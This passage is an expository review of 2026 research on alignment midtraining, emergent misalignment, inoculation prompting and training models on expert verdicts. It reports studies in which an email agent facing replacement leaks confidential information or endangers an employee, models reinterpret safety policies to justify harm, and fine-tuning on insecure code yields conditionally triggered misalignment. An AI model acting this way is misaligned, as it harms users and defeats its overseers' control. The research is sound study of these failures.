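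This last point is less secure than the rest. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with six open models, and measured whether the documents had more effect when the cheese conversations followed:

extra effect = (both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose a model picks the cheaper item 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with only the cheese training, 60% with only the document training and 80% with both. The document training adds 10 points on its own and 25 when the cheese training follows it, so the extra effect is 15 points, or 0.15.

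Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, America and affordability. The extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve comparisons, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, the family that Li and colleagues used, it was 0.16 for America and not detectable for affordability. For Mistral's Nemo, it was 0.20 for affordability and almost zero for America. In three of the six models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese training than with it. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the materials and trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Even so, the documents' own influence looks more dependable than the extra effect of combining them with the cheese training.

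### A larger test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In this test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. They wrote a specification that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, and none involved email agents.

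| Share of tests with a harmful action | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested the released models again and got similar figures. They measured 67%, 48% and 3% for Qwen2.5, and 51%, 14% and 11% for Qwen3. In their test, the documents helped Qwen3 only slightly more than demonstrations alone, so most of the evidence for a large advantage comes from Qwen2.5.

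The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations for a comparable result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the demonstrations included reasoning. But with 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did equally well with and without the documents. Both versions had almost stopped taking harmful actions, so the test could no longer show a difference between them. The documents may therefore have taught, with fewer demonstrations, something that enough demonstrations would also have taught, which is still useful to a journal because P will never write 80,000 verdicts.

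Training on documents first may also make the improvement last longer. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, further fine-tuned two of the released Qwen3 models on ordinary, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the one trained on documents first. They ran this comparison once, so the exact figures could easily change if it were repeated.

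A language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. They generated documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then example conversations that showed those traits. They tested the model in situations unlike the examples, such as playing a therapist to a client with escalating delusions. The example conversations helped on all four safety tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the conversations. But the team went many weeks without any benefit from midtraining, and they often damaged the model's general abilities. Their early midtrained models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them. A journal that checked its model by asking it what P cares about could be misled in the same way.

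### Explained rules and more rules

A journal that wants to prepare a model for new cases could ask P to explain the existing rules or to write more detailed ones. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the values and motives behind each rule, and one added many subrules instead. The two longer versions were about the same length, and the researchers used equal amounts of training text for all three.

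Adding either subrules or explanations to the bare rules reduced harmful actions. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and zero.

This fits Anthropic's finding that advice that includes good reasons can improve behaviour in quite different situations. But it doesn't show that explanations are better in general. Subrules may work just as well when the new cases resemble ones somebody foresaw. P's rules don't cover replication studies, so an explanation of why P likes new findings would probably help more there than a longer list of what counts as new.

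### How many examples a description is worth

If documents can replace most of the demonstrations, we can measure a description's value by the number of examples it replaces. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) works out this measure for a learner that gets a description and some examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning.

The learner has to estimate d numbers, which we can think of as the weights an expert gives to d criteria. Each example gives one case's scores on the criteria and the expert's total, which includes a random error of variance 1. The description gives an estimate of each weight. The true weights vary around these estimates with variance 1/c, so a larger c means a more specific description.

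If the learner knows almost nothing else, the description alone leaves an average squared error of d/c in its predictions. With t examples and no description, the best possible learner has an average squared error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when:

t = c + d + 1

With five criteria and c = 100, each weight is typically within about 0.1 of the description, which is then worth about 106 examples.

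That calculation assumes the description is about the right expert. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it's about someone else, perhaps because the journal has picked up a former editor's policy. Its value then falls from 106 examples to about 4.7. In Nguyen and colleagues' numerical case, the average squared error is 50 with no information and 0.05 with a fully reliable description. Their formula gives about 9.5 for a description that is 90% reliable, and almost all of that error comes from the chance that the description is wrong. Making the description more precise by raising c from 1 to 100 increases its value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7.

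An unreliable description can become useful once the learner has seen examples, because the learner can use them to tell whether it applies. After 100 examples, the same description helps as much as another 83.5 would. A reliable but incomplete description also becomes more useful. One that covers three of the five criteria helps as much as 3.2 examples at the start and 44 after the learner has seen 100, because by then the examples have filled in much of what the description left out.

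A page about P's priorities is therefore most useful to the journal when combined with P's verdicts. In the mathematics, a somewhat inaccurate account of those priorities counts as a less specific one, which does much less harm than a 10% chance that the account is completely wrong.

The calculation describes an ideal learner. Nguyen and colleagues gave language models the same kind of problem. The models underused very specific descriptions when they had to answer without reasoning first, but most came close to the ideal when they could reason. The formula also doesn't measure how much documents help in midtraining, where they change the model's parameters instead of appearing in its prompt.

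### When the examples contradict the documents

In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few fine-tuning examples conflict with the documents a model was trained on first. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew, which maximises profit, or follow a charter that shares work out fairly and never mentions cost. They trained models on documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both rules lead to the same crew.

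In separating cases, the rules lead to different choices of crew. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of these cases after training on the charter documents. After training on the profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew in 92% of them. This result is clearer than the cheese experiment's because the crews, the charter and the fine-tuning examples were all invented for the experiment, and both trained versions were given the same test cases.

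The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the charter reduced the other model's profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

Baines and colleagues treat this as a weakness of midtraining, which it is for a developer who wants good values to survive some bad data. But it is partly useful to someone who wants to copy an expert. If the documents misdescribe P, a few of P's verdicts on the right cases could correct the model. A few mistaken verdicts could also mislead the model if the mistakes all point in one direction, as they would if P favoured famous laboratories.

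Contrary examples don't always override the documents so easily. Baines and colleagues also added contrary examples to Li and colleagues' test of harmful actions. When 2% of the demonstrations were contrary, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, but to 65% without them.

The dispatcher model that had stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it. Like the early Gemini models, it could state a rule that it usually didn't use.

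Documents can also help a model follow rules that never come up in the examples. In another version of the experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but only five of its seven clauses ever mattered. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't seen the charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the documents raised the figure only from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller still when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions.

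Fine-tuning can even make a model less likely to follow a rule it has already learned, if the examples leave that rule out. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, trained models on documents about its rules, and then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four of the rules. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in 75% of the test questions that called for them, but after 1,024 examples it used them in only 50%. In the smallest model, the figure fell from 48% to 9%. If the journal's policy is to reject papers with hidden conflicts of interest but P's file contains no such papers, fine-tuning on the file could make the model less likely to apply the policy.

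### The same answers to a different request

The request in a training example can change what the model learns from the answer. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment.

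The original study didn't find the effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Secure code didn't produce it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Giving users flawed code fits a general rule of harming them if they didn't ask for it, but a rule of helping them if they want it for a security class.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how surprising the answer is. Suppose a model gives a flawed program a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.90 after a request for flaws. If we treat the program as a single answer, training's upward push on its score is 0.99 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. When the request already makes the answer likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere else.

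They tested this idea on traits that are easier to measure. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, each training prompt began with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction and asked about other subjects, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish in the training answers, the model learned mostly to write in capitals.

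Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. These models also became misaligned to some degree, while models trained on popular tastes did not. If P likes papers that most editors would find strange, a model trained on P's verdicts may therefore learn some misalignment along with P's taste. Adding an instruction that describes P's taste to the training prompts might prevent this, but the journal would then have to keep the instruction when it used the model, or risk losing the taste as well.

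Giving the training data a harmless purpose also doesn't remove the bad behaviour completely. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, after training on the educational version of the code, still gave misaligned answers when new prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

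These models had learned a harmful rule and a condition for using it. A developer who tested them only on ordinary questions would have concluded that they hadn't learned the rule. Similarly, the journal's model could pass a test on new manuscripts that resemble the old ones and fail a test on manuscripts that don't, or the reverse, so neither test can replace the other.

### Rules that spread too little or too far

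De la Fuente and Conmy studied a simple rule, so it was easy to see whether a model had carried it over. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on maths problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other things, such as what gift to buy. They wanted the model to box every final answer, but outside maths it did so only 10.3% of the time. The examples fitted the narrower rule "box the answers to maths problems" just as well, and the model mostly learned that rule instead.

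When every training answer began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate of boxing outside maths rose to 94.5%. The rate was similar, at 97.4%, when the researchers left the boxed answers out of the training loss. A model can therefore carry a habit to new subjects even if training never directly rewards it.

The sentence states a policy without giving a reason, so the experiment is weak evidence about explanations. As a control, the researchers replaced the sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which doesn't mention boxes, and the rate was still 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. More than half of the improvement can therefore come from something other than the stated policy, and de la Fuente and Conmy don't know what it is.

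Another experiment used a richer trait, concern for animals. Some training answers expressed this concern within practical advice, while others gave the same advice but justified it mostly on practical grounds. Training on the answers with explicit concern led the model to express more of it on new questions. In this case the trait spread to new subjects but not to all of them, since the model didn't bring up animals when asked about programming.

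The Google DeepMind team had the opposite problem with one of Gemini's traits. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples of it doing that. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples showed when to ask but not when to answer directly. A file containing only P's rejections would have the same defect, however good the reasons in the letters.

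### Whose rule it is

In the experiments with cheese and with trading crews, the developer gave two models identical answers, so the answers can't explain why the models learned different rules. The people who wrote the documents chose the rule, which made the documents a second source of instruction. They would be one even if the rule were exactly what the expert had in mind.

By this standard, a model can still learn an expert's judgment from answers, even though pretraining also consists of documents. We can test this by keeping the documents fixed and changing the answers. If the model's choices change, that change comes from the expert rather than from whoever wrote the documents. Plunkett and colleagues gave their invented characters random attribute weights that no document contained, and the models' choices came to reflect those weights. In the trading experiment, changing 2% of the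 answers reversed the model's usual choice.

P could write the documents. The model would then learn both from what P does and from P's account of it, including any mistakes in that account. Midtraining also needs millions of words, so the journal would have a language model expand P's few pages into articles, memos and case studies, and the expanded text would include guesses about whatever P left out.

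The journal could use the same method to find out which questions P's verdicts leave open. It could train one copy of a model on documents that describe P as valuing new findings for their own sake, and another on documents that describe P as valuing whatever changes readers' minds, then fine-tune both on P's file. If the copies give the same verdict on a replication study, either P's verdicts or the shared pretraining has determined that verdict. If they disagree, the journal has found a paper to show P. The method works only for rules that someone has thought to write down, but the journal could use it to identify which of P's future verdicts are worth paying for.

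## Three models trained on expert verdicts

In 2026, three groups of researchers trained language models on verdicts about research ideas, financial documents and philosophical arguments. None of the training files contained attribute weights, stated confidence, rejected alternatives or reasons. The models could learn those parts of a judgment only from the verdicts or from pretraining.

| Subject | What the file recorded | Who decided it | Training method |
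|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | The tier of the journal that published each paper | Past editors, and the experts who ranked the journals | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Financial documents | A label, or the place where boilerplate begins | Non-experts, with investors deciding contested cases | Reinforcement learning |
| Philosophical critiques | A rating of each critique | Human experts | Supervised fine-tuning with soft labels |

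### Predicting where a paper appeared

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) set out to train models to identify which untested research ideas deserve attention. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers ("exceptional", "strong", "fair" and "limited"). Each paper took the tier of its journal, so nobody judged the individual ideas for the training data. A language model condensed each paper into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the authors and the journal.

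In management, the researchers fine-tuned four models on 4,479 pitches, each paired with a one-word tier. They then tested the models on 120 other pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Who or what predicted the tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven untuned leading models, on average | 31.1% |
| The best of those, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
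| The same experts, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| The best fine-tuned model, Qwen3-4B | 59.2% |

Qwen3-4B is a small model, and training it took about an hour on one graphics processor. Its lead over the experts looks real, but their majority vote was a weaker benchmark than it sounds. Each of the 48 experts rated eight pitches, so each pitch got only about three ratings, and the researchers left out the 31 pitches on which the vote was tied. The experts were right on 37 of the remaining 89 pitches (42%), and Qwen3-4B was right on 71 of all 120 (59%). With samples this small, chance could have moved either figure by nine or ten percentage points.

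The experts also faced a harder task. The survey asked them to rate the quality of each idea, but the correct answer was the tier of the journal. Unlike the models, they had not seen thousands of example pitches matched with their journal tiers.

Much of the difficulty was deciding where one tier ends and the next begins. The experts agreed on the exact tier hardly more often than chance, but they agreed moderately well on which ideas were better. The untuned models had a similar problem. Their instructions didn't mention that a quarter of the pitches belonged to each tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. At most 30 of those could be right, so it couldn't have scored above about 38% however well it understood the ideas.

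The untuned models did far better when Gong and colleagues showed them two pitches at a time and asked which was from the higher tier. GPT-4.1 was right on 76.0% of these pairs before fine-tuning and 84.3% afterwards. Fine-tuning therefore improved its ability to rank ideas, but the model already had most of that ability. A large part of the gain on the four-tier test probably came from learning where the boundaries between tiers fall in this particular list of journals.

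The models may also have learned which topics go with which tier. In psychology, where the best model scored 85.5%, the "fair" journals include specialist ones on ageing, happiness and the psychology of women, and the "limited" ones include *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could classify a pitch about prayer correctly without assessing whether the idea was good. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, the untuned models wouldn't have stayed so close to chance. But only fine-tuning gives a model the information that this list puts religion in the bottom tier.

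The researchers tried a prompt that named lists of journals but excluded it from the main comparison because the untuned models began matching pitches to journals by topic and style. A fine-tuned model could do the same without naming a journal, and it could also use the methods of the study being pitched. One sample pitch mentions a two-by-two experiment and another a three-wave survey of employees and their partners, although the paper describes the pitches as free of methods.

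Management is a better test than psychology because most of its journals cover similar subjects. The models trained on management pitches averaged 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, compared with 65% for the best models trained on each field's own pitches. If the management models had mainly learned what makes an idea good, we would expect more of what they learned to carry over to other social sciences.

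### Decisions missing from the file

The file contains only published papers, so it leaves out ideas that every journal rejected. Three exceptional journals may have rejected a paper labelled "fair", or its authors may never have submitted it to a journal of that rank.

Suppose an editor at an exceptional journal rejects a manuscript, which a strong journal then publishes. The training data labels the manuscript "strong" and doesn't include the rejection. If the editor had accepted it, the label would be "exceptional", but it wouldn't show which editor made the decision. The labels therefore combine the decisions of thousands of editors with authors' choices about where to submit. A model can learn from them how a field tends to sort its papers, but not how any one editor judges.

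Gong and colleagues say they use the tier as a stand-in for a field's evaluation of a paper, and they don't claim that it measures quality. They also warn that the models may inherit a bias towards incremental work. That would be a serious fault in a model meant to copy P, who gives originality more than twice the weight of rigour.

The models predicted held-out answers on pitches from the same field well above chance, which meets the minimum standard for learning a judgment. Nobody tested them on cases that separate good ideas from fashionable ones, such as ordinary ideas on popular topics and original ideas on neglected ones.

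### Confidence, short pitches and old records

The fine-tuned models were more confident, on average, when they were right. In management, each of the three models with published figures was right about 11 or 12 of the 12 pitches it was most confident about. A journal could use a model's confidence to decide which pitches need a person's attention. The experts' confidence was much less informative, averaging 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong.

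The models' probabilities are less reliable than their ranking. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. In management, the gap was about 10 points for GPT-4.1-nano but 36 points for Qwen3-4B. If Qwen3-4B was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 95%, while 59% of its answers were right. It was the most accurate of the three models but the worst calibrated. Because this measure compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy, even perfect calibration wouldn't show how sure any editor was.

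The researchers also shortened the test pitches to 40 to 60 words. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Both models had been trained on the same file, and GPT-4.1-nano had scored slightly higher on the original held-out test even though it depended more on the longer text. D'Amour and colleagues warned about this kind of result, although these two models also differ in size.

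Old decisions were still useful, but less so than recent ones. Qwen3-30B scored 46.7% on the new pitches after training on papers from 2015 to 2020, compared with 58.3% after training on recent papers. The model trained on older papers put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues think this is because journals have become more selective, so an idea that would once have reached a top journal no longer does. Part of the drop in score could also be because the older training set was a quarter smaller.

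### Reasoning before naming a tier

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing before naming a tier. A model earned 1 point for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighbouring tier and nothing for any other. It got these points only if its reasoning led to the same tier as its final answer. This approach reached 40.3%, far below the 55.0% to 59.2% of the models trained directly on tiers.

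Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment transfers better through examples than through spelled-out reasoning. They cite the experiment in which students rated jams less accurately after writing down their reasons. They may be right, but the scoring rule also put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. If each tier is equally likely to be correct, answering "strong" or "fair" earns 0.40 points on average, while answering "exceptional" or "limited" earns 0.325. The reward therefore encouraged middle-tier answers, but the test gave no credit for near misses.

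The comparison also covers only one way of training a model to reason. Bridgewater's team used reinforcement learning too, with much better results.

### Labels from Bridgewater's investors

The Bridgewater team's post for Thinking Machines covers six tasks. Three involve judging whether a document is relevant, such as whether a central bank's statement signals where interest rates are heading. The other three mainly involve finding where the useful part of a document or email ends and the boilerplate begins.

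The investors labelled only part of the training data. The team first bought labels from non-experts, trained a model on them and had it label the same documents. When the model's label differed from the non-expert's, the team sent the document to an investor. They reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, either the case is hard or the label is wrong.

This saves a lot of expensive time, but it catches careless mistakes better than consistent ones. If a tired labeller marks one story about tariffs as irrelevant, the model will probably label it differently, and an investor can correct the mistake. But if the labellers mark every story about a company's first sale of shares as interesting, the model will learn to do the same, and no investor will see those stories. Bridgewater's investors do differ from other readers here, because they regard a small company's share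 sale as relevant to finance but too minor to interest them. The errors most likely to remain in the file therefore come from consistent differences between how non-experts and investors read the news.

The fine-tuned model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, agreed with the investors on 84.7% of held-out documents, averaged over the six tasks. The best untuned model agreed on 78.2%. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes and cost much less to run. It also passed 80%, the level the team says investors expect before they trust a system in their daily work.

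The post's figures suggest that experts can put a good deal of their judgment into a prompt, despite the team's doubts. With a prompt that only stated the task, untuned models averaged about 50% accuracy. The investors then wrote fuller instructions and split the "relevant" label in two, so that a model could mark a story as relevant but uninteresting. These changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, which accounts for most of the gain from 50% to 84.7%.

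The remaining gain might come from intuitions that the experts couldn't express. It might also come from practice with the format, such as learning exactly where an investor thinks the boilerplate begins. The post gives only averages across tasks, so we can't tell whether the model improved more at judging relevance or at finding boilerplate.

The result also depended heavily on the training method. The team got its best result when each batch contained examples from only one task and the batches cycled through the tasks. Mixing tasks within each batch lowered accuracy by 12 points, to 72.2%. The labels were the same both times, so the difference came from the developers' choices rather than from anything the investors knew.

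The post doesn't report how often two investors agree with each other, so it is hard to judge how good 84.7% is. If they agree on 85% of documents, the model matches an investor about as well as a second investor would, but if they agree on 98%, it does much worse. The two firms also reported the results themselves.

The experiment also meets the minimum standard for evidence that a model has learned a judgment, but it doesn't test the harder standards. An investor who mainly follows interest rates and one who mainly follows trade would both mark the story about China tariffs as relevant, so a model's agreement with the expert on stories like that can't show which kind of investor it has copied.

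### A judge of philosophical critiques

The smallest of the three training files comes from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. The researchers had a dataset of arguments on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, together with critiques of those arguments and experts' ratings of the critiques. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, on a few hundred ratings at a time, and repeated this with five different training and test splits of the data.

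The model rates a critique by giving a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. The researchers trained it towards a bell-shaped curve centred on the expert's rating. With a standard deviation of one digit, for example, a rating of 6 becomes a target of about 40% for 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. If they had trained the model only to get the average right, it could have matched a rating of 5 by giving half its probability to 1 and half to 9.

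The curve makes near misses cheap and large errors expensive, although the doubt it adds comes from the researchers and not from the experts.

The researchers measured how closely the model's ranking of critiques matched the experts' ranking. Fine-tuning improved the match in all five splits of the data. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had seen none of the training ratings.

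Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts had rated 100 critiques at 0.1 or less out of 1. Before fine-tuning, Qwen rated 29% of those written by language models and 10% of those written by people at 0.9 or more. After fine-tuning, it rated none of them that high. The original model may have treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. The dataset may also exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had used other models to filter the model-written critiques, which would tend to keep weak critiques that models overrate.

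The fine-tuned Qwen kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, which rules out simple memorisation of phrases. But the rewrites were not a demanding test of whether it had only learned to distrust a certain style, because even the original model gave nearly the same rating to a critique and its rewrite. A model that had learned to mark down sweeping claims, for instance, would still recognise them in different words.

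The Mandarin translations are more informative. The results were mixed at first, and the fine-tuned model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions. The researchers then trained one model for twelve passes through the data instead of three.

| Ranking error (lower is better) | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

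With longer training, the model did almost equally well in both languages, although it had learned from 262 critiques instead of 343. What it learned therefore can't depend much on English phrasing. This was a single run on one split of the data, so the exact figures may not hold up.

Nearly any competent expert would reject a worthless critique, just as they would reject manuscript D. An expert's priorities matter more when both critiques have some merit. One critique might raise a small doubt about an argument's central premise, while another completely refutes a side remark. Two good philosophers could rank these differently, depending on how they weigh relevance against proof. The published results combine such pairs with easy ones, so they don't show whether the model learned the experts' priorities.

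### Teaching a judgment or calling one up

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes current models as "under-elicited" on this kind of reasoning. On this view, Qwen could already judge critiques better than it usually did, and fine-tuning on a few hundred ratings was enough to bring out that ability. This matters to anyone who wants to copy an expert, because a model that becomes a better judge in general will also agree with P more often, even if it has learned nothing about P.

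A simple calculation supports the researchers' interpretation. If experts give ratings to two decimal places, 343 ratings can carry at most about 2,300 bits of information, which is ordinarily enough to store fewer than 300 characters of English text. That is far too little to teach a model to follow a philosophical argument, so this ability must have come almost entirely from earlier training.

But describing an expert's priorities takes very little information. If we round P's attribute weight for originality to the nearest hundredth, there are 101 possible values, and picking one takes fewer than 7 bits. A small training file can therefore elicit a general ability and also teach the model how a particular expert uses it. The experiments with Macbeth and the other invented characters show that such teaching is possible.

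In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. In 43% of comparisons, people judged its replies to be at least as good as GPT-4's. The training data contained no conversations, but the model could still hold one, and adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this.

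Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* took the idea further, reporting strong performance from models given only examples in their prompts, with no fine-tuning.

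*The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the LIMA paper reported no results on standard benchmarks, and argues that a small set of examples probably isn't enough. The objection has some force, because the LIMA paper relied heavily on people's preferences, and people can mistake a good style for a good answer.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, found this problem when they fine-tuned smaller open models on many of ChatGPT's replies. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of facts, programming and mathematics, the imitations did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write like ChatGPT, with overviews, lists and an authoritative tone. One imitation, asked to compare two methods of reinforcement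 learning, produced a well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

Imitation worked much better when it was narrow. The table shows scores on a test of factual questions.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model before imitation | 20 |
| After training on ChatGPT's replies to all kinds of request | 15 |
| After training only on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
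| ChatGPT | 31 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. These models are old and small by current standards, but the result still suggests caution with written expert answers. A model trained on P's rejection letters could quickly learn to sound like P, and authors who lack P's expertise might not notice that the judgment behind the letters differed from P's.

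Fine-tuning can also make an ability harder for a model to use. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on everyday chat replies written by a different model. The fine-tuned models did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning and seemed to have lost part of their mathematical ability. Qwen models declined in this way even when the replies came from stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

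A small amount of further training on a model's own earlier chat replies, which were unrelated to the test problems, usually restored most of the performance it had lost. The researchers tentatively suggest that imitating another model had pushed the models into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they weren't good at using. Training on lists of numbers from that other model, which contain no reasoning to imitate, lowered performance much less.

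If that explanation is right, training on human experts' written reasoning might cause similar trouble, since that text is also unfamiliar to the model. The three 2026 experiments on expert verdicts avoided this risk. Gong and colleagues trained their best models to produce a single word, the critique judge learned to produce a single digit, and Bridgewater's model learned from its own reasoning. This may be one reason training on bare verdicts worked as well as it did, even though verdicts contain so little of the expert's thinking.

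The models probably learned different amounts in the three experiments. The journal-tier models must have learned something new, because a model couldn't work out from general ability alone where Gong and colleagues' experts put the line between "strong" and "fair". But the untuned GPT-4.1 could already rank most pairs of ideas correctly. At Bridgewater, written instructions got the model to produce much of what the investors wanted, and training added a smaller gain that could have come from learning either their taste or the details of the task.

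The evidence of learning from the experts in particular is weakest for the critique judge. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the experts more closely than the fine-tuned Qwen did, even though Opus had not been trained on any of their ratings. Opus did this through a general ability to judge arguments, and fine-tuning could have improved that same ability in Qwen.
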